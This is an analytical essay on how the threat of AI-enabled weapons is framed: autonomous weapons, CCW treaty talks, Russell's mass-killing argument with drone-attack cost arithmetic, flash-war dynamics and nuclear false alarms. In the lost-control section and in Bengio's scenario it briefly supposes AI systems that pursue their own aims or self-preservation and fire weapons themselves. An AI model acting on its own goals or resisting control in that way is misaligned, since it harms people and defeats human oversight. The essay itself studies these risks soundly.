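# AI and Weapons as a Threat to Humanity: How the Risk Is Framed and What the Framing Does to Policy

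## What is being combined, and what "threat to humanity" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human judgment, such as recognizing a face or planning a route. Armed forces now use it to pick out tanks in satellite images, steer drones and advise commanders. Campaigners, scientists and officials have warned for more than a decade that joining AI to weapons threatens humanity, and governments have met in Geneva over the same period to discuss rules. Those who give the warning do not all have the same machines or the same disaster in mind. Some picture swarms of cheap drones hunting people through a city. Others fear a nuclear war started by a computer error. Still others object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even if it always chose correctly.

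### Four combinations

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Someone has usually described the target beforehand, perhaps as a shape or a radar signal, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to that description. The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Such a weapon need not contain AI. A naval mine that explodes when a hull comes near is a very simple machine, but it is autonomous on a broad definition. AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognize, and it can also make the weapon's behavior harder to predict or explain.

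*AI targeting support* is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to approve. For example, it might analyze a week of drone video and produce a list of suspected rocket launchers for an officer to review. No weapon is fired without approval, so a person formally makes the decision. The value of that approval depends on how long the officer spends reviewing the list and whether there is anything to check it against.

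AI could also be used in *nuclear command*, the sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides what to do and sends the order. It could have a role there without controlling launch, for example by sorting warning data. AI outside the command system could also unsettle the nuclear balance. *AI Convergence*, from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, describes several ways this could happen: better surveillance could weaken the deterrent value of a nuclear arsenal, hackers could reach the weapons, and AI-made disinformation could escalate a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also an American nonprofit, notes that 41 of 46 weapons and related systems in the United States' nuclear modernization plan will receive new or upgraded digital components. That figure is more relevant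 to hacking than to machine judgment, since digital components don't necessarily contain AI.

The last combination is AI that *helps people make* biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The finished weapon may use only old technology. The Future of Life Institute warns that chatbots lower the level of biological skill a person needs to obtain a dangerous pathogen and turn it into a weapon, and that AI systems could generate thousands of new chemical weapons, most of them missing from government watch-lists. Such software generates candidate molecules, which someone still has to make. NTI reports that AI outperformed 94% of PhD-level virologists in a test in April 2025. Such a test measures what a system knows, but does not show how much that knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory.

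### The treaty, and how consensus works

Of the four, only autonomous weapons have a long-running treaty forum devoted to them. The forum is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's protocols, separate agreements attached to the main text, cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so nuclear, chemical and biological weapons fall outside it. AI targeting support mostly falls outside it too, because a person still approves the target.

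The CCW decides by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal by objecting, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out. The wording therefore tends to be what the most reluctant government will accept. In November 2026, for instance, some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" rules on autonomous weapons, so the conference agreed to "develop" them instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A government can also join a consensus and put its own reading on the record. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey's delegate accepted a text on autonomous weapons on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, and added that the work should not become a step toward a binding treaty.

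### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the human's role in the process that runs from finding a target to attacking it, usually called the "loop". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch distinguished the possible human roles in 2012.

A weapon with a person *in* the loop does not attack until that person acts, as when a drone's remote pilot picks the target and fires the missile. A weapon with a person *on* the loop acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it unaided, because a sailor would be too slow, but the crew can switch it off. When people are *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. An example is a drone that flies with no radio link and attacks any armored vehicle it recognizes.

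These terms describe a person's role at the moment of attack, but not how well the person judges. Human control is a person's ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force, and to answer for it. Whether someone is in or out of the loop does not reliably show how much control they have. An officer in the loop who approves a hundred targets in an hour may have very little. A captain who releases an out-of-the-loop weapon in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, with one enemy warship in range, can no longer stop the attack but understands fairly well what will happen.

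Governments exploit this looseness. At a September 2026 meeting, recorded in a United Nations transcript headed *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and asked for legal clarity instead of many national interpretations. The Russian delegate also called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods.

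### Why states have no agreed definition

Autonomy comes in degrees, and any definition of an autonomous weapon will cover some country's existing weapons. The United States Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. This definition covers guns like the Phalanx, a type that navies have used since the 1970s. France has reserved the term for fully autonomous systems that can change their own rules of operation, which covers hardly any weapons now in service. Anyone who expects a ban on autonomous weapons has a reason to prefer the narrower definition.

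RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that in October 2025 states also still disagreed over whether the definition should include the word "lethal". If it does, a government could argue that the treaty doesn't cover a weapon built to destroy radars, even though such a weapon could kill the radar's crew. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a week of talks in which the chair rewrote the opening section of the draft, and delegates discussed the revision on Thursday and more wording on Friday.

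They have since come closer. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft from which diplomats in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts worked, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. In September 2026 the group adopted a revised version by consensus. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called it a "working characterization" and said, according to the United Nations transcript, that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. He also distinguished two cases. If the attackers have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group of targets. If they have named only a class of targets, such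 as tanks, and the system works out which ones to attack, the characterization covers the system.

States therefore share a non-binding description but no legal definition, and the quality of that description is disputed. Shortly before states adopted it, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, found the draft wording workable and urged states not to narrow it (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). After the adoption, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, The Straits Times). Describing a weapon also does not ban it, and the ICRC's main objection to the draft was that it did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

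### Three senses of "threat to humanity"

The other half of the warning, "threat to humanity", is even vaguer. "Humanity" can mean all human beings or the quality of being humane, and a threat to it can mean at least three things.

The gravest meaning is *existential risk*, the philosophical term for a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A less severe meaning is mass death, and the gap between the two is easy to underrate. A weapon that killed a million people would be among the worst in history, yet more than 99.9% of the world's population would survive. To claim that a weapon threatens extinction, someone would have to show that it could do far more damage than that. The case for preventing a million deaths doesn't require any argument about extinction.

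The remaining sense is injury to humane values, which does not depend on the number of dead. In August 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint appeal published by the ICRC that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", namely the targeting of human beings by machines. They also wrote of lives lost and of future generations, but in their appeal those generations do exist, and would inherit a world with weaker legal protections in war, in which it is harder to hold anyone responsible.

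A speaker can move from one sense to another within a minute, as Guterres did before the Security Council in December 2024 (Daily Tribune, 2024). He began with the loss of human control over the use of force and with algorithms that had reportedly helped to select targets, where the threat is to particular people in particular wars. He then turned to the integration of AI with nuclear weapons, which could kill many millions. After a sentence on quantum computing and digital security, he concluded that the fate of humanity must not be left to the "black box" of an algorithm. UN Geneva (2024) opened its report with that conclusion. At another Council meeting in September 2025, according to the United Nations record, he began with humanity's fate, then called for human judgment in every use of force and a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and then turned to nuclear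 decisions.

Guterres has some reason to group these dangers together, because his one remedy, human control, is a sensible answer to each of them. But evidence of one danger is not necessarily evidence of another. If targeting software puts the wrong family on a target list, that is strong evidence of danger to civilians but almost no evidence about whether humanity will survive.

*The weaponization of artificial intelligence* (Dresp-Langley, 2023) calls machines that can kill without human control an unprecedented threat to humankind. Yet one of its central complaints, that these machines fail the principle of discrimination, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, is a serious charge that also applies to many older weapons. Space War reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots has said killer cyborgs like those in the *Terminator* films are unlikely to exist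 for decades, if ever, but has warned that giving machines decisions over life and death is an existential risk. The evidence needed to support that warning depends greatly on whether the campaigners meant extinction or a moral loss.

### Framing

Scholars of politics and the media call such choices framing. The standard definition comes from the political scientist Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. A framing need not be false, since two people can describe the same drone accurately and still lead their listeners to want opposite things done about it.

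Four framings recur in the debate on AI and weapons:

- The *mass-killing framing* is the claim that autonomous weapons could be used to kill very large numbers of people cheaply.
- The *lost-control framing* is the claim that AI could start or widen a war nobody chose, or turn weapons on people.
- The *dignity framing* is the claim that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide who is killed.
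- The *arms-race framing* is the claim that states compete for military AI and that falling behind is the main danger.

The arms-race framing differs from the others in that the party in danger is usually a nation and the suggested remedy is to build faster, while the other framings tend to suggest limits. A speaker who mentions a "race" may still want it stopped, so the word alone does not show which framing they are using.

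### Convergence, and a test

The Future of Life Institute groups several of these dangers under the term *AI convergence*. AI, like many technologies, is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Convergence occurs when AI amplifies the dual-use character of another technology, whether biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber. The Institute argues that policymakers have studied each technology in isolation and so miss the risks that arise when technologies are combined.

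It divides these risks into convergence *by technology* and convergence *by security environment*, but defines neither term. Its examples suggest that the first covers cases where someone uses AI to make or operate the other weapon, such as by designing a pathogen or writing malware. The second seems to cover cases where AI changes the conditions around a weapon but not the weapon itself. For example, if AI helps an enemy find a missile submarine, the submarine is no more destructive than before, but its owner may become readier to fire early for fear of losing it.

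The idea has spread. In 2024, Guterres spoke of a "convergence" of AI with other technologies that amplifies the risks "exponentially". *Converging Risks*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is based on meetings the Federation held with the Institute. At the report's presentation, the Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, described AI as a "force multiplier" across nuclear, biological, cyber and military systems, in a statement published by the Federation. Both "multiplier" and "exponentially" are figurative unless the speaker specifies what quantity grows and by how much.

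That gives a test for every argument that AI and weapons together threaten humanity, which is whether the combination adds something that neither has alone. Nuclear arsenals could already kill hundreds of millions of people without AI, so an argument about AI in nuclear command has to show that AI makes their use more likely. An argument about biological weapons has to show that AI gives dangerous people an ability they could not have got from a library or a colleague. For drone swarms, the obvious addition is that an attacker would no longer need a pilot for each machine. The test is awkward for the dignity framing, because a landmine also kills without anyone deciding on the victim. Defenders of that framing must either explain why a machine that classifies people wrongs them in a way that a mine does not, or accept that the wrong is much older than AI.

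## The argument that cheap autonomous weapons could kill on a mass scale

The best-known case for the mass-killing framing comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaigners who wrote to him in 2013 were worried about accidents, such as a robot mistaking a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Russell (2022) came to regard that emphasis as a strategic mistake. Governments could reply that good software would make fewer errors than soldiers do, and the American and British delegations in Geneva did say something like that. What worried Russell was a weapon that worked. He also doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals, so in 2015 he offered the diplomats an argument from self-interest. It runs roughly as follows:

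1. An autonomous weapon needs no operator, so only money limits how many an attacker can use at once.
2. Such a weapon can pick its victims by face, or by visible signs that they belong to some group.
3. It is cheap and easy to copy.
4. Small groups and tyrants would therefore gain a power to kill that once took an army.

Russell explained the point about numbers in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees, because its software repeats the same steps as often as the hardware allows. "It's the same with death," he said. He also conceded that an attacker with a few dozen drones gains little from autonomy, since human pilots would do the job better, a point that people who repeat the argument tend to leave out. Autonomy becomes necessary when the attacker wants to use tens of thousands of drones.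 AI and drones together therefore add something that neither has alone, but only in attacks above a certain size.

Weapons that can select their victims are useful to people who would have no use for a nuclear bomb. Russell gives the examples of a swarm that kills every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group, and leaves the buildings standing. He adds that deaths in such a conflict could rise from ten to a hundred thousand without crossing any line that everyone would recognize as a calamity.

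The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by 4,667 AI researchers, predicts that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argues that, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing through the black market. Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that holds a million of them. He calls this speculative, but there is evidence that a charge that small could kill. In 2018 a Swiss government drone center tested a three-gram charge on a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

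### *Slaughterbots*

Russell turned to film after a senior American defense official seriously assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. *Slaughterbots*, funded by the Future of Life Institute, premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. In its opening scene, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes faces, dodges a hand and blows a hole in a mannequin's skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder members of the US Congress and student activists. The drones are computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

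The fictional executive boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. In a city of a million people, that would mean 500,000 deaths. Even if every drone killed one person and none missed, each could cost no more than $50. The executive is a salesman, and the film-makers may have meant him to exaggerate.

### What the arithmetic depends on

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker sends 10,000 drones costing $1,000 each and that one in ten kills one person. The attack would cost $10 million and kill 1,000 people. The number of deaths is the total spending divided by the cost of a drone, times the share of drones that kill. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

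| Assumption | Drones sent | Total cost | Deaths | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $1,000 each, 10% kill | 10,000 | $10 million | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Half of the drones kill | 10,000 | $10 million | 5,000 | $2,000 |
| Defenses stop nine in ten of the drones that would have killed | 10,000 | $10 million | 100 | $100,000 |
| Each drone costs $5,000 | 10,000 | $50 million | 1,000 | $50,000 |
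| Transport and launch add $1,000 per drone | 10,000 | $20 million | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| The attacker can bring only 1,000 drones within range | 1,000 | $1 million | 100 | $10,000 |

The price is the least uncertain of these numbers. The most recent full version of the argument, by Center for AI Safety researcher Choussat (2026), puts a basic explosive-carrying drone at about $500. A module that lets it finish an attack after losing its radio link costs about $500 more. Choussat expects a machine that can search a building for people to cost thousands of dollars within a few years, if it does not already. In Inkstick's *The NYT op ed page just published an AI weapons infomercial*, a critic of the Pentagon warns against trusting official claims that weapons of this kind will be cheap. But even if these estimates are five times too low, many governments and a few armed groups could afford the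 attack.

Transporting the drones adds to the cost of an attack, but mainly it limits how large the attack can be. A small drone with an explosive charge flies for about 15 minutes, so somebody has to bring it close to its victims first, and hiding 10,000 drones near a city is much harder than hiding ten.

The success rate matters most to the result because nobody has measured it and it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It is also the product of several rates. If half the drones reach the area, half of those get past the defenses and 40% of those find and kill someone, the overall rate is 10%. If each step is half as likely, the overall rate drops to just over 1%. Choussat reports that three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets in current wars, but those drones mostly have human pilots and fly against armies that expect them, so the figure is a poor guide to an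 attack on an unprepared town.

Russell told Crowder that a drone that worked half the time would be good enough for an attacker, which is true if the drones fail independently. But ten thousand copies of the same software may all fail for the same reason. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out that if drones share information, one drone's mistake can become the mistake of all 10,000. He was thinking of civilians killed in error, but the same flaw could ruin an attack. A large attack may therefore be closer to all or nothing than to a steady 10%.

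Deaths per drone would also fall as the attack grew. The first drones would find people in the open, but later ones would find them behind doors, and some would chase victims whom another drone had already hit. Russell says of the film's message, "You can launch as many as you want," but deaths would not rise in proportion to launches.

Cheap mass murder was possible before drones. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 estimated that the plot cost its organizers between $400,000 and $500,000. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so the cost per death was far lower than in any row of the table. But the plot took years of preparation and 19 men willing to die, and airlines locked their cockpit doors afterwards. Drones would give an attacker a method that could be repeated without finding more people willing to die.

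### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, responded to the film a month after its release. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a failed argument. He accepted that the basic technology exists. In passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he disputed four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defense works against them, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film.

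Russell and three co-authors, one of them Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, replied in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their reply at length. As evidence that such weapons could be mass-produced, they cited the Switchblade, a small American drone that factories were already making to kill soldiers and that could just as well be used on civilians. It still needed a radio link, but the Pentagon was paying for research to reduce that need. They also doubted that defenses would keep up, citing the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had as strong a reason to find a countermeasure as anyone ever had, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its defenses were at most 1.5% effective. They added that the Islamic State, with an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions of such drones on a black market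 if one had existed.

The comparison with the Blitz is a good warning against trusting that a defense will arrive in time, but it is less useful for estimating the death toll. About 43,000 British civilians died in the Blitz, roughly one per sortie, although nearly every bomber got through and each carried a heavy bomb load. Drones can seek out people, which those bombers could not do, so the success rate of drones needs its own evidence and cannot be inferred from the weakness of the defenses.

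Later evidence on defenses partly supports each side. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) cites a count of 537 counter-drone products on the market and notes that nets or ordinary guns may stop some drones. Choussat answers that jamming, the most important defense in Ukraine, doesn't affect a drone that takes no outside instructions, and that nets and pulse weapons can protect a site but are hard to extend across a city. Both are probably right. Chicken wire can protect a parliament's windows but not everyone who walks to work, and a city that has never suffered such an attack will have put up very little of it.

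Scharre is more persuasive about terrorists. He argues that no ban can keep crude homemade weapons from them, since hobbyists can buy the parts. Russell mostly agrees about small numbers, but he argues for a treaty because large numbers need factories, and because the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept anyone from mass-producing chemical weapons whose recipes are easy to find. Taken together, and though Scharre did not intend it, these arguments suggest that a treaty could do little about an attack with 20 drones but perhaps a good deal about one with 20,000. Choussat is more pessimistic, because drones have so many legitimate uses that governments have mostly failed to restrict them. He too expects the main customers to be hostile states looking for a cheap deterrent, with terrorists supplied by those states or by smugglers.

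It is still uncertain when such weapons could be built. In 2017 Russell guessed that a wartime crash program could produce the film's weapon in under two years. Nine years later Choussat still describes putting the parts together as the remaining obstacle, though he thinks it is a small one if the attacker doesn't care who dies. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group with a podcast, in December 2025 that the drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not cooperate, and that true swarms were likely over the next several decades. Thousands of drones hunting separately could also kill a great many people, so the scaling argument doesn't require true swarms, but it does require drones that reliably choose their own targets. Picking out one ethnic group is harder than flying at anything that moves, so the cheapest version of the weapon is likely to be the least selective.

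### Easier wars and obedient weapons

The scaling argument is often accompanied by the claim that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, because a government that risks machines instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify to the public. The 2015 letter presents this as the downside of a real benefit, fewer casualties for the weapon's owner.

The evidence that uncrewed weapons lower the barrier to using force comes mostly from remotely piloted aircraft. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not amount to "hostilities" that needed its approval, in part because they involved no ground troops and little risk of American casualties. This is a fairly direct case of low risk making force easier to use. But uncrewed aircraft can also make it easier to hold back. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone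 in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Michael Horowitz lists two similar incidents from 2015, when Pakistan shot down an Indian drone and Turkey shot down a drone near its border with Syria, and neither led to war. The record supports the claim that uncrewed weapons make small uses of force easier, but it does not show that they make large wars more likely. Russell himself doubts that robots would keep such wars bloodless. He argues that if armies of machines could settle a dispute, a game of tiddlywinks could settle it too.

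The other claim is that autonomous weapons free rulers from depending on soldiers who might refuse an order. Scharre scorns the film but takes this claim seriously. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he described the refusal of security forces to fire on their own people as one of the last checks on a dictator. That check worked in parts of Eastern Europe at the end of the Cold War but failed in Beijing in 1989, when Chinese troops did fire, so it is real but unreliable. No ruler has yet replaced a reluctant army with autonomous weapons, so the claim about them is an inference from how soldiers behaved. The inference is reasonable, though a ruler would still need technicians to run the machines and police to govern the survivors.

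The argument's assumptions look doubtful for a terrorist but much more plausible for a government attacking its own citizens. A terrorist has to smuggle drones past a state that is trying to stop him, and may get only one attempt. A government has no border to cross, controls whatever defenses exist, and can buy drones openly and try again the next day. Kallenborn, who is skeptical about drone swarms in several other roles, thinks some states may be drawn to them as weapons of genocide. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes murdered hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, which took a very large number of willing participants. Autonomous weapons could make killing on that scale possible with far fewer.

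### Mass death, extinction and the label

Cheap autonomous weapons could kill on a mass scale, but the number of deaths depends on who attacks. A well-funded group that achieved the starting rate in the table could kill hundreds or a few thousand people in a surprise attack. Russell's benchmark is a million deaths from one typed command. At a 10% success rate, that would take ten million drones and $10 billion, which some governments could afford but almost nobody else could. The success rate would also have to stay that high while a whole population hid or fought back, which is hard to believe unless the victims have no protection at all.

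The argument does not extend to human extinction. At the same rate, killing eight billion people would take 80 billion drones and $80 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year, and the last survivors would be the hardest people to find. In these statements, Russell warns of a danger to international security and ordinary people's safety, not to the species. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, does write of a threat to humanity's survival, but he links it to a different danger. His essay *Militaries will use AI to wage deadlier biological and chemical warfare*, in the November 2023 issue of the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*, begins with drones that recognize faces and moves on to chemical and biological weapons, all of them in human hands. He mentions human survival only when he imagines AI systems that pursue their own preservation and fire missiles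 themselves. A reader who combines these passages will mistakenly conclude that cheap drones could end the species.

Whether autonomous weapons are "weapons of mass destruction" is a harder question, partly because the term has no settled definition. Campaigners applied it to autonomous weapons early, and within about a week of the 2015 letter it was in the title of Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Kallenborn notes that the United States government alone has used 20 definitions. Some list nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which excludes drones. Others go by the number of dead, which would include hijacked airliners. He instead asks why people set these weapons apart, and finds three reasons: how much harm they do, how hard it is to spare civilians, and the unusual way they kill, by disease, poison or radiation.

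Drones kill with explosives and bullets, so they don't meet that last criterion. Kallenborn argues that a large enough swarm can meet any threshold for harm, though he rates swarms as less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. He also argues that armed swarms that choose their own targets endanger civilians because they can't yet tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, and he concludes that these swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction. The argument about civilians is weaker than it looks, because a single drone can have the same flaw without being able to kill on a mass scale. Russell argues more convincingly that a million rifles are not a weapon of mass destruction because they need a million people to fire them, while a million autonomous drones might need only a handful. By that reasoning, the label fits a large stockpile that a few people can launch, but not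 autonomous weapons as a class, which also include guns that shoot down missiles.

A rule against mass killing could therefore be much narrower than a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2019 Russell met in Boston with supporters and opponents of a ban, and they discussed requiring a minimum weight and explosive charge, on the model of an 1868 declaration that outlawed small exploding bullets. Such a rule would forbid the swarm of tiny drones and allow the autonomous submarine. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing, but he objects that it would accept in principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

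## The argument that humans could lose control of war, or of the weapons themselves

The lost-control framing concerns violence that nobody in charge intended, unlike Russell's scenario, in which the weapons kill the people the attacker wants dead. People use this framing for three different arguments. The first is that opposing automated weapons could react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. The second is that AI could mislead the officials who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The third is that an AI system could pursue aims of its own and turn weapons on people. This last risk differs from error, because a drone can mistakenly shoot at a glint of sunlight without having any aims, and a machine with aims need not make that kind of mistake.

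### Weapons that react to each other

A physicist and a political scientist in Germany, Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, described how a war could start this way. In outline:

1. During a severe crisis, two hostile states deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other.
2. Each side programs its swarm to respond to an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may not survive to respond.
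3. One swarm's software mistakes something harmless for an attack, such as sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or an abrupt turn by the other swarm.
4. It fires, the other swarm fires back, and the fighting spreads before anyone on either side understands how it began.

Only the first shot is a mistake. The second swarm responds to a real attack, as its designers intended, so better target recognition on that side would not help. Neither side can find the problem in advance, because it would have to test its software against the enemy's, which the enemy keeps secret.

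Programs that react to each other already get into runaway loops in civilian life. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price an out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Neither rule is foolish by itself, but together they pushed the price to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by more than 5% in a few minutes. An automatic stop in the futures market paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war" and pointed out that battlefields have no such stop. An exchange can halt all its traders at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no authority can halt two armies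 or undo their attacks.

The comparison is better at explaining how such a war could start than how it could grow. Share prices can fall as fast as computers exchange messages, but missiles take time to reach their targets. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missile salvos might take about ten hours and a ground invasion at least several days, no matter how good the software is. Swarms also run out of drones. A true flash war is therefore most plausible in computer networks, where attacks can take seconds, or between forces already within range of each other. Elsewhere leaders would have hours to stop the fighting, though by then they might face the loss of ships and an angry public.

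Scharre thinks it may take 30 or 40 years before large-scale war moves too fast for human commanders to keep up with. His main reason is that armed forces are slow to change how they fight, so rapid progress in AI may not shorten that time by much, though pressure from a rival could. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but admitted that it might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

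Automated weapons have a fairly reassuring record so far. Schneider says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, that about 40 armed forces have used them since the early 1980s and that they have not started a war. But most of these weapons shoot down missiles, and two ships' missile defenses can't provoke each other if neither ship fires a missile. Crews have also seldom left them in automatic mode. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that if only one side has autonomous weapons, there is no loop of systems reacting to each other. The danger they describe arises mainly in a confrontation between well-equipped rivals, such as the United States and China.

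### How a rare error becomes a likely one

Suppose each encounter between two such forces has a small chance *p* of a false engagement, in which a weapon fires when nobody is attacking. The chance that *n* encounters in a row pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false engagement is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the weapons behave correctly in 99.99% of encounters, *p* is one in 10,000. With 1,000 encounters a day, the chance of at least one false engagement is then about 9.5% over a day, 50% over a week, and 95% over a month-long standoff.

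These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly whether a false engagement would lead to war. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, but Iran did not go to war over it. If one false engagement in 1,000 led to war, a year of the encounters above would carry about a 3.6% risk of war. That is still alarming for a war nobody wants, but it is far below 95%. Scharre says that history offers no real examples of accidental wars, and he doubts that an incident between drones would cause a full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

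The calculation also treats errors as independent, but drones that run the same software may all misread the same sunset. If errors came only in bursts of ten, with the same average rate, they would occur on about one day in a hundred instead of one day in ten. But ten drones firing at once look much more like an attack than one does. The value of *p* would also change. Commanders tend to loosen the rules for opening fire when they expect an attack, which is also when encounters become more frequent, and an enemy might deliberately trick the sensors.

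Finally, the sum doesn't account for what human crews would have done. The crew of the *Vincennes* made this kind of error too, and a machine might make fewer of them per encounter. But people have one advantage that is hard to program. An officer can order a crew to defend itself but not to start a war, and the crew will usually interpret that sensibly.

Scharre's remedy is what he calls human circuit breakers. The idea dates back to at least 2015, when an essay in Defense One used "human circuit breaker" for a person who can shut down an automated system that misbehaves. In Scharre's version, a weapon that reaches set limits cannot continue until a person acts. For example, a group of drones might be able to return fire once and then have to withdraw until an officer authorized more. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes adapting stock-market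 circuit breakers to the software that advises commanders as well.

A state can install a circuit breaker without its enemy's agreement, but an enemy who learns the limit can attack just beyond it. That risk is probably worth taking in a crisis that both sides hope to survive without a war, but once a war has begun, commanders will be tempted to switch the limit off. Scharre concedes that a related idea, an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modeled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, is meant for peacetime confrontations and might not hold in war. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep swarms apart, concluded that states would not give up so much military capability, and called for a ban instead. A ban would require those states to give up even more, so a circuit breaker seems more likely to be adopted than either.

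### AI in nuclear warning and command

Leaders can lose control of a war even without autonomous weapons. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article in a military journal with an imagined nuclear exchange between the United States and China. Leaders on both sides authorize it, nobody is sure afterwards what caused it, and neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. The scenario illustrates why keeping a person in charge of the launch decision, as several nuclear powers have promised to do, may not be enough, because that person bases the decision on information that machines have gathered and sorted.

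Nuclear decisions are so vulnerable because there is little time to make them. A ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and a state that fears losing its own missiles in their silos may plan to launch them on warning, before the enemy's land. AI could analyze the signals faster and leave more time to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect a faster answer. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may compress response times and make failures harder to correct.

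The standard example of a false alarm is from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report for good reasons. He knew the system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. It had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, writes that reporting an attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation. No one can know that, since Petrov had no authority to launch and his superiors might have had the same doubts.

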